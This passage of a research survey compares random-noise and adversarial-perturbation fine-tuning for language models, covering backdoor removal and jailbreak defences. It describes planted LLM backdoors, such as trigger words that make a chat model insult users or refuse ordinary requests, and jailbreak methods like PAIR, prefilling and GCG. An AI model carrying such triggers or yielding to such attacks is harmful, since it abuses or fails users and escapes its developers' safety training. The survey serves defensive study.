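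*SMART* (2019) instead penalises changes in the model's predictions, as virtual adversarial training does. Its second component, Bregman proximal point optimisation, discourages each update from moving the model too far from its previous state. Write $x$ for the embeddings of a text and $p_\theta(x)$ for the model's predicted probabilities. SMART's first component adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

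$$\lambda \max_{\|z\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}_S\big(p_\theta(x),\,p_\theta(x+z)\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\mathrm{KL}_S$ is the symmetric KL divergence, which adds the divergences measured in both directions.

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, kept the symmetric penalty and removed the maximum. Their method, R3F, minimises

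$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S\big(p_\theta(x),\,p_\theta(x+z)\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

or draws each entry of $z$ uniformly between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. A variant, R4F, also limits how much the final classification layers can magnify a change in the hidden state.

R3F takes slightly more compute than simply adding noise, because it computes predictions for both the clean and the noisy input. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, ordinary fine-tuning takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes per update and R3F takes 4. SMART and FreeLB take $3 + 3S$ for $S$ search steps, which is 6 with one step and 12 with three.

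Aghajanyan and colleagues tested their methods on RoBERTa-Large, a pretrained model from 2019, using tasks from the GLUE benchmark. On CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, the best scores were 69.4 for well-tuned plain fine-tuning, 70.6 for SMART, 71.1 for FreeLB and 71.2 for R3F. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, SMART and R3F tied at 91.1% on the main development set, which is held out from training.

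These best scores don't show which method is better, because the SMART and FreeLB figures come from those methods' own papers, while the R3F figures are the best of ten runs. Median scores are more informative, and they are mixed. R3F scored higher than SMART on MNLI (91.10% to 90.85%) but lower on SST-2, a sentiment task (96.2% to 96.6%). Well-tuned plain fine-tuning beat both on SST-2, with 96.9%. R3F also omits SMART's second component, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search, but it does show that a method using much less compute can achieve about the same accuracy.

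The other experiments did not include adversarial training, which might have produced larger or smaller gains over plain fine-tuning. XLM-R Large, a multilingual model, averaged 80.9% on a 15-language version of MNLI after plain fine-tuning, 81.2% with R3F and 81.4% with R4F. R3F also helped BART, a text-generating model, summarise Reddit posts, raising its score for word overlap with human summaries from 24.19 to 30.31.

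Aghajanyan and colleagues attribute the benefit to preserving general features that fine-tuning would otherwise destroy, a loss they call representational collapse. To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained a single linear layer on top for each of six other tasks. Either R3F or R4F beat both plain fine-tuning and SMART on every task.

If the main benefit of noise is preserving pretrained features, there is no obvious need to find the worst direction. But safety training has to change how a model responds to harmful requests, and a penalty that keeps the model close to its pretrained state could preserve some of the behaviour that safety training is meant to remove.

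### Noise that follows the data

Noise need not be equally strong in every direction. In layer-wise noise stability regularisation (LNSR), which Hua, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization*, proposed, the training code adds Gaussian noise at a lower layer $b$ and penalises the change it causes at every layer $r$ above:

$$\sum_{r \ge b} \lambda_{b,r}\,\big\|f_{b,r}(x) - f_{b,r}(x+\delta)\big\|^2$$

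Here $x$ is the input to layer $b$, and $f_{b,r}$ is the part of the network from layer $b$ to layer $r$. Each term is a squared length, so the penalty can't become negative, which removes the unwanted term that Bishop had to argue could be ignored.

A second version adds noise only in the directions from an input to its nearest neighbours in the data. This is still random-noise training because it uses no gradient, but less of the perturbation goes in directions in which real inputs never vary. It is one way to reduce the disadvantage of random noise in high dimensions.

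LNSR grew out of an experiment on a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large. Hua and colleagues injected noise 5% as large as the original signal and tracked it through the layers above. The noise shrank in the lower layers but became volatile in higher ones, around layers 14 to 20. Models tended to be more accurate when the noise disturbed their higher layers less. They report that LNSR outperformed both FreeLB and SMART in accuracy.

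### NEFTune and the question of longer answers

The best-known use of embedding noise in chat models is *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). For a text of $L$ tokens with embeddings of $d$ entries each, its code draws $Ld$ numbers uniformly between −1 and 1, multiplies them by $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$, and adds them to the embeddings. Training then continues as usual, with no KL penalty or second forward pass.

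Each uniform number has variance 1/3, so the noise has a total length of about

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{Ld}{3}} = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{3}}$$

however long the text is. Longer texts therefore get less noise per token. With $\alpha = 5$, 512 tokens and 4,096 entries per embedding, the total length is 2.9 but each token moves by only about 0.13. Jain and colleagues checked 5,200 training examples and found that noise with $\alpha$ up to 15, the largest value in their main experiments, never moved a token closer to a different token's embedding.

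"NEFTune: Noisy Embeddings Improve Instruction Finetuning" tested noise on LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction dataset. The test used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares the model's answers to 805 instructions with those of Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Adding noise to the embeddings during fine-tuning raised the win rate from 29.79% to 64.69%. With three other training datasets, the gains were between 7 and 10 percentage points.

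The unusually large gain on Alpaca may come from NEFTune reducing how closely the model copies its training answers. Text-Davinci-003 helped write the Alpaca dataset and is also the opponent in AlpacaEval, so a model that copies those answers closely is imitating the model it has to beat. The model trained with noise reproduced the wording of its training answers less often, and its loss was higher on the training data but slightly lower on a different dataset.

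The noise-trained model also wrote much longer answers, averaging 1,062 characters instead of 375, and both human and automated judges tend to prefer longer answers. Jain and colleagues checked whether length explained the result, using LLaMA-1 models trained on Alpaca. The plain model won 32.4% of comparisons. Its win rate rose to 48.0% when it was asked for long and comprehensive answers, and to 38.6% when it was forced to write at least 250 tokens. The noise-trained model won 62.0%, although its answers were slightly shorter than the forced ones. Length explains some of the gain but probably not all of it.

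Other checks found smaller effects. When ChatGPT was the judge instead of GPT-4, the Alpaca gain for LLaMA-2 fell from 35 points to 14. In a small human study, the researchers themselves preferred the noise-trained model on 88 of 140 instructions and the plain one on 30, with 22 draws. This is a 74.6% win rate without the draws, whereas GPT-4 gave the noise-trained model 92.8% when it compared the same two models directly. Jain and colleagues also trained each model at three noise levels and reported the one that ChatGPT rated best on AlpacaEval. This selection favours NEFTune somewhat.

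*Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) tested NEFTune on question answering, where models are scored against a reference answer and long replies have no obvious advantage. With 200 training examples from TweetQA, a set of questions about tweets, NEFTune raised LLaMA-2-7B's score from 68.1 to 69.3. On SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, it raised Qwen-2.5-7B's share of exactly correct answers from 58.0% to 58.1%. These runs updated only a small number of added weights, and Jain and colleagues had already found that NEFTune helps less in that setting.

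Jain and colleagues also compared NEFTune directly with FreeLB, which uses an inner search. They fine-tuned LLaMA-1-7B on Evol-Instruct, a more complex instruction dataset, and used ChatGPT as the judge. Plain training won 62.30% of comparisons, FreeLB won 63.48% after tuning, and NEFTune won 67.45%. The recovered share is 4.4, but this doesn't show that noise is four times as good, because FreeLB's gain over plain training amounts to only about 10 of 805 instructions. The result does show that the search wasn't necessary for this benefit.

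Miyato and colleagues proposed a search and found noise weaker, while Aghajanyan and colleagues and Jain and colleagues proposed noise and found it as good or better. Researchers usually tune their own method most carefully, so a replication by a group that proposed neither method would be more convincing than another favorable result from a group testing its own.

None of these results measures refusals under attack. Jain and colleagues state that they did not rigorously evaluate toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. They also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-Chat, which already had safety training, and warned that the resulting model might be less able to avoid toxic output.

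### What happens when the text changes

A classifier can be very accurate and still easy to fool. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which BERT, a pretrained model from Google, classified 95.6% of ordinary Yelp reviews correctly but only 6.8% of reviews that an attacker had altered.

Miyato and colleagues had doubted that perturbed embeddings would help against such attacks, because a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word and an attacker presumably can't access the embedding layer. They therefore presented their method only as a way to improve accuracy.

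Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* by using several methods to train BERT to judge movie reviews. Some models trained on reviews in which a search had replaced words. Others trained on extra reviews produced by automatic rewriting, such as translating a review into another language and back. Two more used a three-step search for changes to the embeddings. One search raised the loss on the correct answer, and the other raised the change in prediction, as SMART does. The team then ran four word-replacement attacks and averaged their success rates. The table includes results on IMDB and on MR, a set of shorter movie reviews.

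| Training method | Attack success, MR | Attack success, IMDB | Accuracy, MR | Accuracy, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.0% | 63.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Back-translation | 56.5% | 41.6% | 85.0% | 93.4% |
| Word search (A2T-MLM) | 57.2% | 49.2% | 83.9% | 92.7% |
| Embedding search, correct answer | 60.5% | 66.2% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| Embedding search, prediction change | 61.5% | 71.4% | 86.5% | 93.2% |

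The embedding search on the correct answer gave the best accuracy on both datasets but little protection. On IMDB, attacks were more successful on average against models trained with either embedding search than against the model with plain training. The only attack that both searches helped against on both datasets was A2T, which itself uses embedding gradients to choose the word to replace. Back-translation was the best defence on IMDB even though it doesn't search for harmful examples, so the added data was enough there.

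Altinisik and colleagues did not test random noise, but their results show why noise might match an embedding search without being a good defence. Noise can match the search by doing nothing if the search itself doesn't make a model more robust. The search likely failed in part because its perturbations were at most 0.003 long, while replacing a word can move an embedding much further. Jailbreak defences that perturb embeddings use different training goals and perturbation sizes, so this result doesn't rule them out.

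Liu and colleagues were more optimistic. They used a one-step embedding search during pretraining and reported large gains on several difficult datasets, including one that adds distracting sentences to SQuAD passages. But these datasets are fixed in advance, so they don't adapt to the model as an attacker would.

On ordinary SQuAD questions, standard pretraining scored 88.5 and adversarial pretraining scored 90.8. A control for compute, standard pretraining with 60% more steps, took about as long as adversarial pretraining and scored 89.6. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from training for longer. A comparison with random noise would have shown how much of the rest required searching for adversarial perturbations.

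In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen and colleagues compared their methods with NEFTune, which uses random noise. Their basic method takes one gradient step that moves every embedding entry by the same small amount. They tested models on text with typos, missing words and similar changes, which are common in real text and were not chosen to fool these models.

On BLESS, a task about how pairs of words are related, neither noise nor the embedding search clearly helped. With neighbouring characters swapped, both had 57.2% accuracy, against 56.8% for plain training. With characters deleted, accuracy was 61.2% for noise, 60.8% for the search and 60.7% for plain training. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

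A different version, SDBN-h, did help. For part of each training batch, it considers single-character edits and uses the gradient to choose the most harmful one. This raised accuracy to 62.8% on swapped characters and 65.1% on deleted ones. But SDBN-h also trained on misspelled text, and the other arms did not. No arm trained on randomly chosen character edits, so we can't tell whether choosing edits by gradient mattered or the misspellings alone were enough.

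On other tasks, the comparison between noise and search depended on the setting:

- With DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT, and 500 SQuAD examples, the search raised exact matches on text with deleted characters from 51.6% to 54.1%, while NEFTune scored 51.5%. Noise recovered nothing.
- With LLaMA-3.2-1B and 200 SQuAD examples, NEFTune scored 32.7% on text with swapped words, against 32.4% for plain training, 31.6% for FreeLB and 28.4% for SMART. Both searches did harm.
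- With LLaMA-2-7B on TweetQA, FreeLB raised the score on text with deleted characters from 51.6 to 60.6 and NEFTune raised it to 55.1, a recovered share of 0.40. With deleted words, FreeLB still helped but NEFTune did slightly worse than plain training.

The two methods' perturbations probably differed greatly in size. Cohen and colleagues moved each embedding entry by 0.0001 in their basic method but don't give NEFTune's noise scale. If they used $\alpha = 5$, the lowest value in the original NEFTune experiments, the noise on a 20-token sentence in a model with 768 entries per embedding would have been more than 200 times as large as the searched perturbation. The experiments compare two complete training methods, so they can't show how much a perturbation's direction matters at a given size.

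Cohen and colleagues also moved their search from the embeddings into the hidden layers of BERT. On a task with 77 kinds of banking question, accuracy fell from 57.6% to between 6% and 7%. They argue that perturbations this deep create states that no real sentence could produce. But other teams have trained models with hidden-layer perturbations without such a large drop, so a badly chosen perturbation size seems at least as likely a cause.

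## Latent adversarial training against its random-noise control

Casper and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether adversarial perturbations work better than random noise against failures that a developer hasn't foreseen. They planted backdoors in an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model, then fine-tuned each on clean data in three ways: with adversarial perturbations of a hidden layer (LAT), with random perturbations of the same length in the hidden layer, and with adversarial perturbations of the input (pixels for images, embeddings for text). LAT usually gave the best trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance. Its advantage over noise was clear for images but much less consistent for text.

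### How untargeted LAT works

Casper and colleagues used the untargeted version of LAT, which needs no examples of the failure it is meant to prevent. It works as follows:

1. The experimenters choose a layer to perturb. In transformers, a fairly early one worked best: the third of 24 in the text classifier and the fourth of 32 in the chat model.
2. For each batch of training data, the untargeted search described earlier finds a harmful perturbation of the hidden states at that layer, up to length $\epsilon$.
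3. The code clips the perturbed hidden states. It finds the smallest and largest values anywhere in the batch's unperturbed hidden states, and pulls any value outside that range back to its edge. This makes it less likely that the search succeeds by pushing the network into states unlike anything it normally computes.
4. The optimiser updates the weights.

The random arm replaces the search in step 2 with a random draw.

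The choice of layer may have favoured LAT. To choose a layer for the text classifier, Casper and colleagues ran LAT at many layers, scaling the perturbation to the size of the hidden states and averaging three training runs. Most early layers did fairly well and layer 3 did best. Casper and colleagues don't describe a similar sweep for noise, which might work best at a different layer.

Length is also a questionable measure of a perturbation's size in a hidden layer. Pixels all have similar ranges, but one neuron's values may vary a hundred times as much as another's, so the same perturbation can be trivial for one and enormous for the other. Casper and colleagues therefore tried scaling each neuron's perturbation by how much that neuron varied within the batch. This made no clear difference for any of the methods, and they pooled the results.

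The final perturbation may be more or less adversarial, depending on how far the search moves from its starting point. The LAT run in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* limited the perturbation's length to 6.0 and took 16 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. If a search like this starts at a random vector near the limit and moves only a short way, most of the resulting perturbation is still random. Comparing it with pure noise would then understate what a more thorough search could do.

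### Images

The image experiment used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. Casper and colleagues first planted eight backdoors by tampering with the training images. Four were triggered by a 64-by-64-pixel patch, and four by a natural feature that some of the images already contained. Each trigger made the network give a particular wrong label, chosen at random. They then fine-tuned the network with each of the three methods for one pass through the clean training set.

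They tested every checkpoint on ordinary images, on images containing the triggers, and on images altered by 18 of the 20 attacks in a collection by Kaufmann and colleagues. They left out the two attacks that most resembled the ones used in training.

A checkpoint lies on the trade-off frontier if no other checkpoint does better on ordinary accuracy or robustness without doing worse on the other. LAT produced every checkpoint on all three frontiers, which covered unseen attacks, patch backdoors and natural-feature backdoors. So for each noise-trained checkpoint, there was a LAT checkpoint at least as good on both measures.

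Casper and colleagues quantify only the comparison with input-space adversarial training. LAT's improvement in the area under the frontier was 68% greater for both unseen attacks and patch backdoors, and 1.5% greater for natural-feature backdoors. But input-space training was a weak baseline for the unseen attacks, because it left most of its checkpoints more vulnerable to them than before. The results for noise appear only as points in scatterplots, with no number for what share of LAT's gain the noise recovered.

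Noise of the same length as LAT's perturbations could hardly have had a comparable effect in this network. LAT perturbed the activations just before the network averages them across the image and computes a score for each class. For a standard 224-by-224-pixel image, that layer has 100,352 activations (2,048 channels at each of 49 positions). They affect the output only through 1,000 scores, so at most about 1% of independent directions matter. Ignoring clipping, the formula given earlier implies that noise would have to be at least ten times as long as the worst perturbation to do equal damage. The noise run was therefore probably close to plain fine-tuning.

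### A classifier for descriptions of injury

For text classification, Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large to recognise passages that describe people being injured. They used data from a project by Ziegler and colleagues on making classifiers reliable enough for high-stakes use. The eight backdoors were mislabelled sentences, each copied 250 times into the training data. One, labelled as an injury, described a robot doctor skilfully healing a patient.

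These backdoors are closer to memorised examples than to ordinary triggers, which work when added to any text. Removing them means making the model forget eight sentences, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of backdoor.

After fine-tuning the classifier on clean data, the team tested it on ordinary passages, the eight sentences, and passages that people had written to fool an earlier classifier. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen injurious passage above a randomly chosen harmless one.

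This time, LAT beat both other methods in the middle of the frontiers, where checkpoints balanced ordinary and robust performance most evenly, but some of the remaining points came from other methods. A developer who cared much more about one measure than the other might therefore have done as well with noise or embedding perturbations.

LAT improved the area under the frontier by 1.1% more than embedding-space adversarial training did for human-written attacks, and by 1.0% more for backdoors. Differences this small could be due to chance, especially since a frontier keeps only the best of many checkpoints, which favors those that scored well by luck.

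### A chat model and two datasets

The third experiment tested whether Llama-2-7b-chat could forget undesirable text. Casper and colleagues ran it once with Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data (Anthropic-HH), which pairs preferred chatbot answers with rejected ones, and once with BeaverTails, which labels answers as harmless or harmful.

In each case, they first trained the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, to imitate a model that has read a lot of bad text on the web. They also planted eight backdoors, poisoning 25 of the desirable examples for each. Each paired a keyword from the radio alphabet with a nonsensical sentence. "Delta", for instance, triggered a sentence about a profile that shoots pineapples for laundry.

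They then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples with each of the three methods. Perturbing the residual stream worked better than perturbing the queries, keys or values, the vectors that determine what information attention moves between tokens.

The team measured the model's loss on desirable text, undesirable text and the backdoor sentences. A higher loss means the model is less likely to produce that text, so a good method raises the loss on undesirable text and the backdoor sentences without raising it on desirable text.

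On Anthropic-HH, the results for undesirable text fell roughly on a single line across all methods, with models that forgot more of the rejected answers also forgetting more of the preferred ones. Casper and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of answer were very similar. If so, this part of the experiment couldn't have shown an advantage for either adversarial search or random noise. On BeaverTails, where the two kinds of text differ more, LAT gave a better trade-off than embedding-space adversarial training.

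LAT removed backdoors better than embedding-space adversarial training on Anthropic-HH but worse on BeaverTails, although the eight backdoors were the same. Since changing the dataset reversed the ranking of two adversarial methods, one dataset isn't enough to establish whether adversarial search beats random noise.

### Strengthening a backdoor by accident

Random noise and both kinds of adversarial training sometimes made the chat model's backdoors stronger. With certain settings and stopping times, the loss on the nonsensical sentences fell below its starting value, even though the fine-tuning data contained no triggers. Because random noise also did this, the adversarial search can't be the only cause.

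Removing a backdoor may not require perturbations. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoored chat models on 100 clean examples without perturbations, which weakened or removed the backdoor in many cases. In others, the backdoor became more effective. The success rate rose from 94.5% to 98.5% for a backdoor that made Llama-2-7B refuse any request containing a trigger word, and from 92.3% to 99.5% for one that made Mistral-7B insult the user.

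The Llama result in Casper and colleagues' experiment may have occurred because they planted the backdoors in desirable examples. Further training on similar text might have strengthened what the model learned from those examples, including the backdoors. Testing this would require an arm with no perturbations, which the experiment didn't have.

### Limits of the noise control

The missing plain arm also makes it impossible to calculate a recovered share, because further training on clean data can remove backdoors by itself.

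Casper and colleagues also gave the noise the same lengths as LAT's perturbations instead of tuning its length separately, which biases the comparison against noise. They tried several lengths, but even the longest noise may have done less damage than LAT's shortest perturbations.

The experiments also include no jailbreaks, which most later defences address. The chat model's results are losses on fixed text, which don't show how the model would answer a harmful request. The largest model had 7 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than input-space training and harder to configure, and they had no principled way to choose the perturbation size.

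Casper and colleagues' main claim is more about where to perturb a model than how to choose the perturbation. The abstract of the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 compares LAT with adversarial training and doesn't mention noise. In his talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper said that LAT had given models "a much more generalizable type of robustness" than adversarial training alone. The ImageNet results fit that description better than the 1% gains in text classification do.

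### Backdoor removal since 2024

No later study seems to have repeated the test for backdoors or jailbreaks, with one model trained on optimised perturbations of its hidden states or embeddings and another on random ones. Several studies have some of the necessary arms. (Vaccine, a defence against later fine-tuning, addresses a different threat.)

Min and colleagues come closest. They noticed that a trigger makes a backdoored model's hidden states change abruptly from one layer to the next, so their method, CROW, trains the model to change them more smoothly. For hidden states $H_t^{(l)}$ at token $t$ and layer $l$, the penalty is the average over tokens and layers of

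$$1 - \cos\big(H_t^{(l)},\, H_t^{(l-1)}\big)$$

CROW takes one gradient step that moves every entry of the embeddings by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises this penalty. It then trains the model on its ordinary loss plus $\alpha$ times the penalty under that perturbation. The defender needs 100 clean examples but does not need to know the trigger.

In one experiment, the team kept the penalty but removed the perturbation. This experiment and their results for plain fine-tuning on the same 100 examples help separate the effects of the data, the penalty and the perturbation. The table gives success rates for backdoors in Llama-2-7B. The insult backdoors make the model abuse the user, and the refusal backdoors make it decline ordinary requests. BadNets uses one trigger word, VPI uses a short phrase, and CTBA uses three triggers together.

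| Backdoor | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | Penalty, no perturbation | Penalty with adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, BadNets | 65.0% | 21.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Insult, CTBA | 63.3% | 26.1% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Insult, VPI | 13.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Refusal, BadNets | 94.5% | 98.5% | 49.0% | 19.6% |
| Refusal, CTBA | 82.2% | 46.4% | 18.8% | 2.4% |
| Refusal, VPI | 99.0% | 76.8% | 13.3% | 0.5% |

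The penalty alone accounts for about 95% of CROW's improvement over plain fine-tuning on the first two insult backdoors, and for 63%, 63% and 83% on the refusal backdoors. The adversarial perturbation seems to matter for the harder backdoors, and Min and colleagues call it essential.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the results also depend heavily on $\alpha$. On the BadNets refusal backdoor, raising $\alpha$ by 1 reduced the attack success rate against CROW from 19.6% to below 3%. A stronger penalty might also have improved the version without perturbations. That version had some room for a stronger penalty because it scored higher than CROW on a helpfulness test for four of the six backdoors.

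Another variant used adversarial perturbations but penalised only the difference between the original and perturbed embeddings, not the changes between layers. The BadNets refusal backdoor still had a 98% success rate, so adversarial perturbations were not enough without a suitable penalty.

None of these arms used random perturbations, but the control would be very easy to run with CROW. Its perturbation adds or subtracts $\epsilon$ from every entry, so choosing each sign at random would give noise of the same length. With the recommended $\epsilon$ of 0.1 and 4,096 entries per token, each token's perturbation has length 6.4, about 50 times the typical NEFTune noise calculated earlier. This may be well outside the range where the small-perturbation formulas hold, so it's hard to predict how the random version would do.

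*BEEAR* (2024) removes backdoors by searching for perturbations of a model's internal embeddings and training against them. Its ablations vary the layer, the amount of ordinary training data and the extent of the perturbation. At some layers, the method did not bring the backdoor's success rate below 25% within 15 epochs, which is another reason to choose the layer for a noise control separately.

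*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) compares its method, NEEDLE, with four others: fine-tuning on clean examples, fine-tuning on the same examples with the trigger inserted, CROW, and a method that suppresses suspicious components of the model. The comparison does not include random-noise training. NEEDLE edits the weights to remove a backdoor-associated direction from the hidden states. If a backdoor depends mostly on one direction, random noise of matched size would barely affect it.

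### Jailbreaks and reworded prompts

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* directly compares how much random and optimised perturbations harm a chat model. Its method adds one of many learned directions to every token's hidden state at an early layer. The directions start random. An optimiser then changes them so that each causes a large shift in a deeper layer, similar across harmful prompts but different from the other directions' shifts.

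Before optimisation, the directions rarely led to a jailbreak, and most answers began with a refusal. After optimisation, directions of the same length produced several kinds of harmful answer, including role play, computer code and text in other languages. This fits the geometric argument that random perturbations of matched size rarely reach the states that matter for refusal.

An ablation compared four ways of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: with no added directions, with one direction aimed at a fixed harmful answer, with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 learned directions, and with all 512. The model trained without directions learned the refusal data fastest but was much more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Training with the single direction reduced that vulnerability, and training with 64 or 512 directions reduced it most, by about the same amount.

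The paper concludes that the diversity of the directions matters more than their number. But no arm used 64 similar directions, so the benefit could come from having several directions of any kind. An arm trained on the random starting directions would have tested whether the search helps.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) trained Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with adversarial embedding perturbations at seven size limits from 0 to 0.1, then tested usefulness and resistance to two jailbreak attacks. The run at zero serves as a plain fine-tuning arm, but the study has no noise arm. Abbas and colleagues took their layer-4 setting for Llama-2-7B from Casper and colleagues and compared LAT with embedding-space training and the original chat model. They had neither a noise arm nor a plain fine-tuning arm.

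Fu and Barez (2025) use a different kind of control in *Same Question, Different Words*, which aims to make models answer equally well however a user words a question. Their benchmark has 100 questions with ten paraphrases each, and the main score is how often a model's answer to the worst paraphrase beats a reference answer from GPT-4. Compared with plain fine-tuning, LAT raised this score from 1.4% to 2.0% for Llama-3-8B and from almost zero to 1.4% for Mistral-7B. The average score over paraphrases fell slightly for both models.

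Fu and Barez's own method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, searches for the largest perturbation that leaves the loss almost unchanged. The reasoning is that a paraphrase can move the hidden states a long way while keeping the same meaning. Its worst-paraphrase scores were 2.0% for Llama and 1.6% for Mistral, about the same as those of LAT, which searches for the most damaging perturbation. Its average scores were higher than LAT's.

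However, the evidence is weak. Their method mixes perturbed training with plain fine-tuning, and it did much worse without the mixture. The scores are also unstable. The method's worst-paraphrase score for Llama-3-8B was 2.0% in the main experiment and 5.0% in the ablation, a bigger difference than any between LAT and plain fine-tuning.

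## Jailbreak defences: what the data and the search each contribute

One family of jailbreak defences trains on refusal examples and adds perturbations found by an inner search. The main experiments on targeted LAT and its successors had no random-noise arm, so they don't show whether random perturbations would have worked as well as searched ones. The experiments that include plain refusal training do show how much of the robustness comes from the data. One successor picks a harmful direction without searching for it, which tests whether the compute-intensive search in adversarial training is necessary.

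### Targeted LAT

Targeted LAT searches for perturbations to the model's hidden states that make a given harmful answer likely and, for jailbreaks, the refusal unlikely. The optimiser then updates the weights to make the refusal likely and the harmful answer unlikely while those perturbations are in place. The model learns to refuse even when something pushes its hidden states towards compliance.

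Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the hidden states of the prompt, because the search and the weight update use different answers. Perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, so they perturbed four evenly spaced layers, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each.

The Llama-3-8B experiment compares the original model, refusal training alone, and refusal training with perturbations, found by search, to the embeddings and hidden layers. Refusal training alone also trained the model to make the harmful answers less likely, so the arm with perturbations had no extra data. Among the attacks, PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request until the attack succeeds, and prefilling supplies the beginning of the model's answer. AutoPrompt and GCG use gradients to find strings of text that draw out a harmful answer, and a many-shot attack fills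 the prompt with examples of harmful compliance.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with searched perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.613 |
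| MT-Bench (conversation) | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |

Averaged over the six attacks, the success rate fell from 19.6% to 6.0% with refusal training, and to 1.8% when perturbations were added. The refusal data therefore accounts for about three quarters of the total drop. The perturbations removed more than two thirds of the successful attacks that remained. They helped most against PAIR, where refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable.

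These small percentages are not very reliable. An automated grader decided which attacks succeeded, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate from manual checks that, in some cases, most of the attacks it counted as successes may have failed. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the hidden-layer and embedding perturbations, because the same arm used both.

On Llama-2-7B, the team compared this defence with R2D2, which keeps a pool of harmful prompts and uses GCG to make them more effective as training proceeds. Targeted LAT matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure and took about a thirty-sixth of the GPU time. So a defence against text attacks doesn't have to search over text during training. Untargeted LAT did as well as the targeted version against some attacks but much worse against others.

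### Continuous adversarial training

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced at about the same time, perturbs only the embeddings. Write $E(x)$ for the embeddings of a harmful prompt $x$, $y$ for the refusal and $\tilde{y}$ for the harmful answer. The search looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon} \; \log p_\theta\big(\tilde{y} \mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

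where the limit $\epsilon$ applies to each token separately. Training then minimises

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid E(x)+\delta^*)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')$$

The first term favours the refusal over the harmful answer, with weight $\alpha$. The second preserves good answers $y'$ to ordinary requests $x'$. A variant called CAPO drops the ordinary requests. It trains the model to prefer the refusal by a set margin relative to the original model's preferences, which discourages it from drifting towards refusing everything.

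CAT helps some models much more than others. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) retrained four models with CAT and averaged the results of four kinds of attack. The attack success rate fell from 85.6% to 7.5% on Zephyr-7B and from 85% to 10% on Mistral-7B. It hardly changed on Llama-2-7B (11.3% to 10.6%) and rose slightly on Llama-3-8B (5% to 6.3%), but the Llama differences mean little with only 40 test prompts. The comparison doesn't include refusal training alone, so some of the large gains on Zephyr and Mistral may come from the data.

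CAT can also do damage that does not show up on multiple-choice tests. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it lowered Mistral's MMLU score by less than a point. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* reports a test in which a language model compared open-ended answers with those of an older OpenAI model. CAT cut a later Mistral-7B's win rate on this test from 91.0% to 15.8%. The two teams used different training settings, but a developer who checked only MMLU could miss such a loss.

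### A harmful direction without a search

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, replaced the search with a simple average. Their method, ReFAT, works as follows:

1. Every four training steps, the code recomputes the refusal direction at each layer from the current model's hidden states on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.
2. For about half of the harmful training examples, the code removes this direction from the hidden states, in roughly the last three quarters of the layers.
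3. The optimiser trains the model to refuse anyway. Harmless examples go through unperturbed.

ReFAT trains the model to recognise harmful requests without the feature it normally relies on most. It uses the same direction for every prompt and computes no gradient to choose the perturbation. Yu and colleagues report that it needs 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass per update, compared with 11 of each for CAT and LAT.

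There was good reason to expect the refusal direction to matter in real attacks. In tests of four jailbreak methods on three chat models, successful jailbreaks shifted the hidden states, on average, away from refusal far more than chance would predict. Resetting the refusal component to its value for the original, undisguised requests stopped most of the jailbreaks from working.

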